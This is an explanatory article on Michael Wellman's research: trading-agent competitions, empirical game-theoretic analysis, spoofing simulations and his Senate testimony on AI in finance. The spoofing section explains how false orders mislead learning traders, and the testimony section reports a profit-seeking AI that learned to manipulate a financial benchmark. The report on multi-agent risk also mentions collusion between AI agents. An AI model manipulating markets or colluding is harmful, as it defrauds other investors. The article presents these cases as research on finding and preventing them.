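TradingDynamics, the start-up where Wellman worked from 1998 to 2000, provided businesses with auctions, exchanges and reverse auctions, in which suppliers compete to offer the lowest price. Internet News' *Ariba Adds to Services with $400 Million Acquisition* reported that Ariba, an e-commerce company, was buying TradingDynamics for about $400 million in stock and expected to complete the deal in early 2000. Internet News' later *Ariba Looks to Enhance B2B Services* dates the purchase to November, which must mean November 1999, because ESJ's *Ariba Swallows TradeX* described the agreement as recent on 12 January 2000.

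The price shows how much Ariba wanted online trading services near the height of the dot-com boom. It is a poor measure of what Wellman's research was worth, because Ariba bought a whole business and paid for it in its own highly valued shares.

### The first Trading Agent Competition

By 2000 Wurman was an assistant professor at North Carolina State University, and he and Wellman led the group that organised the first Trading Agent Competition. In the University of Michigan's *Lab sponsors competition for e-commerce robots* (2000), Wellman called the contest "a good way to focus the research community on a common challenge".

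Wellman, Greenwald and colleagues (2002) also gave a scientific reason for it in *The 2001 Trading Agent Competition*. Companies kept their successful trading programs secret and didn't care to discuss the unsuccessful ones. Researchers had therefore tested their own agents against opponents they had also designed. These tests could easily mislead, because the success of a trading strategy depends on what the other traders do.

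Each game set eight agents against one another for 15 minutes. An agent played a travel agent with eight clients, who wanted to visit Boston during the same five days but differed in their preferred dates, hotels and entertainment. It had to bid in 28 auctions at once:

- Eight sold flights, in unlimited numbers, at prices that moved up or down at random.
- Eight sold hotel rooms, 16 for each night at each of two hotels. The 16 highest bidders got the rooms, and all paid the sixteenth-highest bid.
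- Twelve let the agents trade tickets for baseball, the symphony and the theatre among themselves.

The difficulty was that the goods depended on one another. A client without flights both ways and a room for every night was worth nothing. For a complete trip the agent earned

1000 − 100 × (days away from the preferred dates) + hotel bonus + entertainment bonus,

where the first term counts the days by which arrival and departure each missed the client's wishes. One client in the finals wanted to stay from day 1 to day 3, valued the better hotel at $125 and valued baseball at $113. Its agent sent it home a day early but provided both extras, for 1000 − 100 + 125 + 113 = 1,138 points. That agent earned 9,443 points from its eight clients, spent $5,364 and made $75 by selling tickets, so its score for the game was 4,154.

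The preliminary rounds ran over the internet on AuctionBot, as *Agents & Automated Online Trading* describes, and the finals took place in Boston on 8 July. *The First International Trading Agent Competition* (Stone and Greenwald, 2000) counted 22 entrants, though the organisers later gave the number as 18. The winner was ATTac-2000, by Peter Stone, Michael Littman, Satinder Singh and Michael Kearns. The scores below come from the winners' own account, *ATTac-2000* (Stone, Littman and colleagues, online since 2011). The last column, from Stone and Greenwald, compares the value each agent got from assigning its purchases to clients against the most it could have got.

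| Agent | Average score over 13 games | Share of best possible assignment |
|---|---|---|
| ATTac-2000 | 3,398 | 100% |
| RoxyBot | 3,283 | 100% |
| Aster | 3,068 | 99.6% |
| UmbcTAC | 3,051 | 99.4% |
| ALTA | 2,198 | 97.1% |
| DAIHard | 1,873 | 98.3% |
| RiskPro | 1,570 | 96.7% |
| T1 | 1,167 | 98.8% |

Thirteen games were too few to separate the top four statistically. The gap between them and the rest is much larger, and the last column shows that skill at assigning goods explains little of it. T1 came last although it captured nearly 99 per cent of the available value, and the value it missed would account for only about 100 points a game.

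### What the entries taught

The gap came mostly from hotels. Once an agent had bought a client's flights, it could lose the whole value of the trip if it didn't get a room, so bidding about $1,000 for the room made sense. In the preliminary rounds only a few agents did this. They always got their rooms and paid far less than they had bid, because the sixteenth-highest bid set the price and that bid was low. Other designers copied them. By the finals there were often more than 16 very high bids for the same rooms, prices soared in the last moments, and many agents finished games with negative scores.

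ATTac-2000 also bid high, but it used closing prices from earlier games to predict which rooms would become expensive and planned its clients' trips around them. *Autonomous Bidding Agents in the Trading Agent Competition* (Greenwald and Stone, 2001) reports that the agent did about as well as its closest rivals while hotels stayed cheap, then pulled ahead when prices rose in the final games.

Stone and colleagues checked this explanation by running their agent against simplified versions of itself. Against seven that bid high without predicting prices, ATTac-2000 scored an average of 9,526 points more than each opponent. When only two of the seven bid high, its lead over those two was 209 points, which was not statistically significant. Predicting prices helped because other agents were driving them up. It would also have failed if all eight agents had been copies of ATTac-2000, because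 they would all have chosen the same "cheap" rooms and lost heavily.

Wellman and his colleagues changed the rules for the second contest, in October 2001. Flight prices now tended to rise, so agents that waited tended to pay more. A randomly chosen hotel auction closed each minute, so agents had to bid seriously before the end. They also entered the previous year's winner in a preliminary round, with one line changed to suit the new rules. It averaged 2,412 points, while the best new agent averaged 3,164. This gap is good evidence that the field had improved, although an agent designed for the old rules was at some disadvantage.

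The 2001 winner, livingagents, assumed that hotels would cost what they had in the past, bought all its flights immediately, placed high bids for the rooms it needed and never checked hotel prices again. It beat a new version of ATTac by 3,670 to 3,622, a margin that Wellman and colleagues thought luck in the assignment of clients could explain. They also explained that such a rigid agent could do so well because its opponents watched prices and avoided expensive rooms, which kept prices steady enough for livingagents to ignore them. The strategy would have failed badly if all eight agents in a game had used it.

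Wellman later wrote *Autonomous Bidding Agents: Strategies and Lessons from the Trading Agent Competition* (MIT Press, 2007) with Greenwald, who had helped design RoxyBot, and Stone. Its authors were the contest's founder and designers of its first two top-placed agents. Wellman also continued to design new games, including one in which agents bid for online advertising instead of hotel rooms (Jordan and Wellman, 2010).

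## How did he come to study agents that reason about one another?

The victory of livingagents in the 2001 Trading Agent Competition depended on who else was playing. To judge whether a strategy is worth using more generally, one has to work out what sensible opponents would do, given that they are judging their own strategies in the same way. WALRAS could not help with this because its agents took prices as given.

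Game theory deals with such problems, but it normally starts from a table or tree that lists every choice and its payoff. The competition's game was too complicated for anyone to write one. Economists usually simplify a market like this until they can solve it on paper, and their conclusions then depend on what they left out. A simulator can keep the complications, but it runs whatever strategies it is given, good or bad, so its output doesn't show how sensible traders would behave.

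Empirical game-theoretic analysis, or EGTA, combines the two. The analyst estimates a game's payoffs by simulation and then analyses the estimated game.

### Who developed the method

Wellman shares credit for the idea with others. In *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024) trace it to a 2000 paper by Olivier Armantier and colleagues, who described games limited to a chosen set of strategies. The earliest example they found of a game estimated by simulation is in William Walsh's 2001 dissertation, in which he simulated firms bidding to join a supply chain. Walsh, who had helped build AuctionBot, then joined a group at IBM that was studying pricing programs. In 2002 he and his colleagues there became the first to recommend the approach explicitly.

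Wellman's group at Michigan named the method and developed it over two decades of doctoral dissertations. Much of the work concerned the Trading Agent Competition. In the 2003 contest, for example, agents ran factories that competed for parts and customers. Prices sometimes collapsed, and an estimated game helped explain why.

His two co-authors came to the subject differently. Amy Greenwald, now at Brown University, had studied pricing programs with the IBM researchers before she worked on the competition. Karl Tuyls started with evolutionary game theory, in which successful strategies spread through a population. He applied it to poker and later, at Google's DeepMind laboratory, to programs that played Go and StarCraft. All three are writing about their own field, but they credit other people with its earliest work, which makes their history easier to believe.

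### A game between two traders

Suppose two traders can each bid honestly or "shade", which means bidding less than the goods are worth to them. The analyst simulates every pairing of these strategies many times. Each number below is the average payoff to the trader choosing the row.

| | Rival bids honestly | Rival shades |
|---|---|---|
| Bid honestly | 5 | 3 |
| Shade | 6 | 4 |

Two honest traders earn 5 each, but either could earn 6 by shading. If only one shades, the honest trader gets 3 and could get 4 by shading too. Once both shade, a trader who went back to honesty would drop from 4 to 3. Both shading is therefore a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no agent gains by changing its own alone. In symbols, strategies *s*\* form an equilibrium if, for every agent *i* and every alternative *s*ᵢ,

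*u*ᵢ(*s*ᵢ\*, *s*₋ᵢ\*) ≥ *u*ᵢ(*s*ᵢ, *s*₋ᵢ\*),

where *u*ᵢ is the agent's payoff and *s*₋ᵢ\* stands for what the others do. Both traders would be better off honest, so an equilibrium need not be a good outcome. It is only one that nobody has a reason to leave.

The analyst next looks for a better strategy, perhaps by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many actions and repeats those that bring higher rewards. Suppose this produces a strategy that earns 4.5 against a shader. Shading by both traders is then no longer an equilibrium, because either trader can gain 0.5 by switching to the new strategy. Game theorists call that possible gain the regret, and it is zero at an exact equilibrium.

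The analyst adds the new strategy to the payoff table and simulates the missing pairings. Suppose the new strategy earns 3.7 against itself, while shading earns 4.2 against it and honest bidding earns 4. If the rival shades half the time and uses the new strategy otherwise, shading earns (4 + 4.2)/2 = 4.1, the new strategy earns (4.5 + 3.7)/2 = 4.1, and honest bidding earns only 3.5. In the new equilibrium, both traders mix shading and the new strategy equally. The analyst can then train another strategy against that mixture and repeat the process until the search finds nothing better.

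In 2017, DeepMind researchers turned this loop into a general procedure called policy space response oracles. The "oracle" is whatever method the analyst uses to find a good response, usually training a neural network by reinforcement learning. According to Wellman and colleagues, the procedure greatly increased interest in EGTA.

### Noisy payoffs and missing strategies

The payoffs in the table are averages of random results, so they contain sampling error. If the payoff in a single run has a standard deviation of 10, then after 100 runs of each pairing the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 1.4, and a real advantage of 0.5 would be hard to distinguish from noise. After 10,000 runs the standard error is about 0.14, and the advantage is detectable.

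Analysts can also get a more precise estimate from the same number of runs by adjusting payoffs for luck. A bidder who happens to value the goods highly in one run will probably do well with any strategy, so the analyst can lower that run's payoff to compensate.

More runs take more computing time, and the number of strategy combinations grows quickly. 28 interchangeable traders choosing among 11 strategies can form over 470 million combinations. But checking a proposed equilibrium requires only the payoffs for the strategies in it and for any single trader who switches to another strategy, so a program can often confirm an equilibrium after simulating a small part of the game.

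Running more simulations can't make up for leaving out a strategy. Wellman and colleagues give an example with three bidders and three goods sold one after another. Each bidder offers 30, 50 or 70 per cent of what the next good would add to the value of its purchases so far. After 10,000 runs of each combination, the only equilibrium without mixing was for every bidder to offer 30 per cent, the lowest figure allowed. The result is good evidence against the two higher bids, but it can't show whether 20 per cent would be better still.

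Adding strategies to a game can reveal a profitable switch but can't remove one. So if the payoffs are accurate, an equilibrium that fails in a small game will still fail when strategies are added, but one that holds may fail later. An equilibrium that also holds against newly trained strategies is more convincing, though how much more depends on how well the training finds weaknesses.

### Spoofing a simulated stock market

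Wellman used the method to study spoofing, in which a trader places misleading orders to move a price and cancels them before anyone accepts. A large false order to buy suggests strong demand, so other traders raise their prices and the spoofer sells to them. US law has banned spoofing since 2010, but regulators have to show that the trader never meant to trade, which is hard because honest traders also cancel orders often.

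In *Spoofing the Limit Order Book* (2017), Wang and Wellman built what they believed was the first computational model of spoofing in a changing market. Xintong Wang did the work as a research assistant at Michigan. A longer article with the same title (Wang, Hoang and colleagues, 2021) added possible remedies.

Traders in the simulated market bought and sold one security over 10,000 time steps. Its underlying value moved at random but tended to return towards 100,000. Each of the 28 or 65 ordinary traders arrived about 50 times, saw a noisy estimate of the value and offered to buy or sell one unit. The traders had private reasons to want more or less of the security, so they could gain from trading with one another. As on most real exchanges, the market matched orders as they arrived and displayed the unfilled ones in a public list, the order book.

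Traders could choose among 11 strategies. Seven, called "zero intelligence", set prices mainly from the trader's own valuation and ignored the pattern of orders in the book. The other four learned from the book. A learning buyer who valued a unit at *v* chose the price *P* that maximised

(*v* − *P*) × (estimated chance that an order at *P* succeeds).

Suppose *v* is 100, and the buyer thinks a bid of 90 has a 50 per cent chance and a bid of 95 has an 80 per cent chance. The expected gains are 5 and 4, so it bids 90. A spoofer then places a huge order at 94. As the order sits unfilled, the buyer counts it as evidence that bids of 94 or less fail. If its estimate for 90 falls to 30 per cent, the expected gain from that bid falls to 3, and it bids 95.

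From time 1,000, the spoofer in the model kept an order for 200 units just below the best genuine bid and moved it whenever that bid changed. Wang and Wellman assumed that the spoofer could react instantly, so nobody could ever accept the false order.

Wang and Wellman tested nine environments, combining three levels of volatility in the underlying value with three levels of noise in what traders saw. They ran each combination of strategies 20,000 times. To keep the number of combinations manageable, they approximated the 28-trader game with four players and the 65-trader game with five.

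Without a spoofer, some traders learned from the order book at equilibrium in all but two markets, which had few traders, high volatility and fairly accurate private information. Learning generally brought prices closer to the underlying value and increased the traders' total gains, but it also allowed a spoofer to mislead the traders who learned from the order book.

Wang and Wellman measured the damage from spoofing by running each market with and without the spoofer, using the same arrivals and valuations both times. Prices rose after the false orders appeared. The table gives averages over the equilibria that included learning traders.

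| | 28 traders | 65 traders |
|---|---|---|
| Largest possible total gain from trade | 18,389 | 43,526 |
| Change in learning traders' gains | −184 | −238 |
| Change in other traders' gains | +19 | +40 |
| Manipulator's profit without spoofing | 201.8 | 46.3 |
| Manipulator's profit with spoofing | 206.1 | 50.5 |

The traders' net loss was about 0.9 per cent of the possible gains in the smaller market and 0.5 per cent in the larger. The last two rows come from a separate test, in which the manipulator bought one unit when the price was low and sold it when the price was high. This made money even without false orders, because the price tended to return to its average. Spoofing added only about 4 points to the profit, but it increased the profit in every environment.

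These comparisons held the traders' strategies fixed, but real traders might stop trusting the order book. So the researchers computed the equilibria again with the spoofer present. Fewer traders learned from the book, but in most environments some still did, because it remained useful. Markets with learning traders still produced larger total gains than markets without them. Spoofing would therefore not disappear just because traders knew about it, and banning the use of the order book would usually cost more than it saved.

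Wang and colleagues tried hiding the best few prices on each side of the book, which forces a spoofer to place orders further from the best prices. Hiding one or two price levels greatly reduced the distortion and generally left the book useful to honest traders, but hiding four often didn't. A spoofer could place small test orders to find the hidden prices, but the effort and the risk of an unwanted trade outweighed the benefit.

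Wang and Wellman named three limits on their results: sampling error, the approximation by smaller games and, "most importantly, restricted strategy coverage". The instant reactions also made spoofing easier than it would be on an exchange. The most secure finding is the general one, that a market whose traders learn from orders can work better and yet be easier to manipulate. The size of the harm depends on the market. In a later study with Wellman, *The Effect of Liquidity*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that spoofing was much less profitable and less harmful where traders could easily buy and sell.

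### From trading programs to AI safety

Wellman had been studying AI in finance since about 2011. This work led him into AI safety when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, chose his project "Understanding and Mitigating AI Threats to the Financial System" for its research programme. Kumar (2016) reports in *AI Researcher Michael Wellman* that the recommended grant was $200,000. Elon Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project funded the programme.

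The project studied how trading programs could destabilise markets, how a price shock could spread through debts between financial firms, and what rules might prevent it. Kumar presents the spoofing simulations as part of this project, although the 2017 paper acknowledges a National Science Foundation grant instead. The institute's money supported research that already had other funding.

Wellman told Kumar that finance was "one of the leading edges of where AI is automating things" and that regulators were "really outgunned" in technology. He hoped that regulating today's trading programs would provide lessons to apply "when the superintelligence comes along". Trading programs already act without human approval, adapt to their surroundings and compete at speeds people can't follow. But Wellman later pointed out that they mostly deal in simple streams of orders. Safeguards that work for them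 may therefore not carry over to systems that can do almost anything.

While he was associate dean, Wellman attended a workshop at Arizona State University where AI experts devised worst-case scenarios and looked for ways to prevent them. The organisers chose his scenario, on stock-market manipulation, as one to examine, according to the University of Michigan's *Wellman participates in AI doomsday prevention workshop*.

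### His evidence to the Senate

On 20 September 2023, in his *Written Testimony before the US Senate Committee on Banking*, Wellman called algorithmic trading the first widespread use of autonomous agents where the stakes were high. He didn't want to judge it good or bad as a whole. His group had found that programs offering both to buy and to sell could help investors in markets with little trading, particularly when the programs competed, but could take money from investors in busy markets.

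He also proposed that exchanges match orders every half-second instead of continuously. Some firms spend heavily on speed because they profit by reacting a few millionths of a second before everyone else. Under his proposal, such a small lead would rarely matter.

His most striking evidence was that an AI in his group's research had learned to manipulate a financial benchmark when its only instruction was to make a profit. A benchmark is a price that determines the value of something else. Suppose a program holds a contract that pays $100,000 for every dollar on the benchmark. If it loses $2,000 on trades that push the benchmark up by ten cents, it gains $10,000 on the contract. A program that learns by trial and error can find this strategy without any concept of manipulation.

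Much of the law depends on whether someone intended to manipulate the market, and it isn't clear whose intention counts here. Wellman called this an "AI loophole" and wanted the people who deploy such systems to be accountable for what the systems do. The official record of the hearing, the Senate Banking Committee's *Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services* (2025), includes a reply from another witness, Daniel Gorfine, a former official of the US futures regulator. He suggested that a firm that deliberately avoided building in controls might be reckless, and that recklessness might come close to intent. That would cover a careless firm, but not necessarily one that took precautions and still failed to foresee what its program would learn.

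The two also disagreed about when to regulate. Gorfine wanted new rules only after regulators had identified actual risks, because broad rules could stop small firms from adopting useful technology. Wellman answered that "responding before the risk materializes is sometimes essential". The benchmark experiment partly supports him, since it revealed a specific danger that regulators could prepare for. But it doesn't show how often the danger occurs in real markets, and Wellman told the senators that because trading firms are secretive, it was impossible to measure even how much they used AI.

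He was cautious about predictions and distrusted anyone who claimed to know where AI would be in five years, or even one. He expected regulators and manipulators to use AI against each other and called the outcome an open question. In his studies, manipulators who evaded detection also became less effective, but he wasn't sure this would always happen. He doubted that anyone could keep powerful AI out of the economy, and thought market design and regulation would largely determine whether it did more good than harm.

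### Research since 2025

Wellman was one of the major contributors to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report on what may go wrong when many AI systems interact. The report describes three kinds of failure. Agents with the same goal may fail to coordinate, agents with different goals may come into conflict, and agents that ought to compete may collude. It argues that making each system serve its owner faithfully won't prevent conflict if the owners' interests differ. Its many contributors did not all endorse every claim, so it is better evidence of what Wellman studies than of his exact opinions.

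The survey of EGTA appeared in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2025. The bibliography *Michael P. Wellman* also lists papers from that year on evaluating AI systems in actual use and on controlling epidemics, an application of game theory far from finance. According to the ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *Gabriel Smithline*, one of Wellman's doctoral students is working on safer AI systems for settings with strategic agents.

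Researchers were still extending EGTA in 2026. Most EGTA studies reduce a game to a table, which leaves out the order of moves and what each player knew when moving. *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2026) uses game trees, which preserve both and let an analyst reject equilibria that depend on threats nobody would carry out. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026) applies EGTA to collusion, one of the dangers in the multi-agent report, by simulating pairs of trained strategies and analysing the resulting game.
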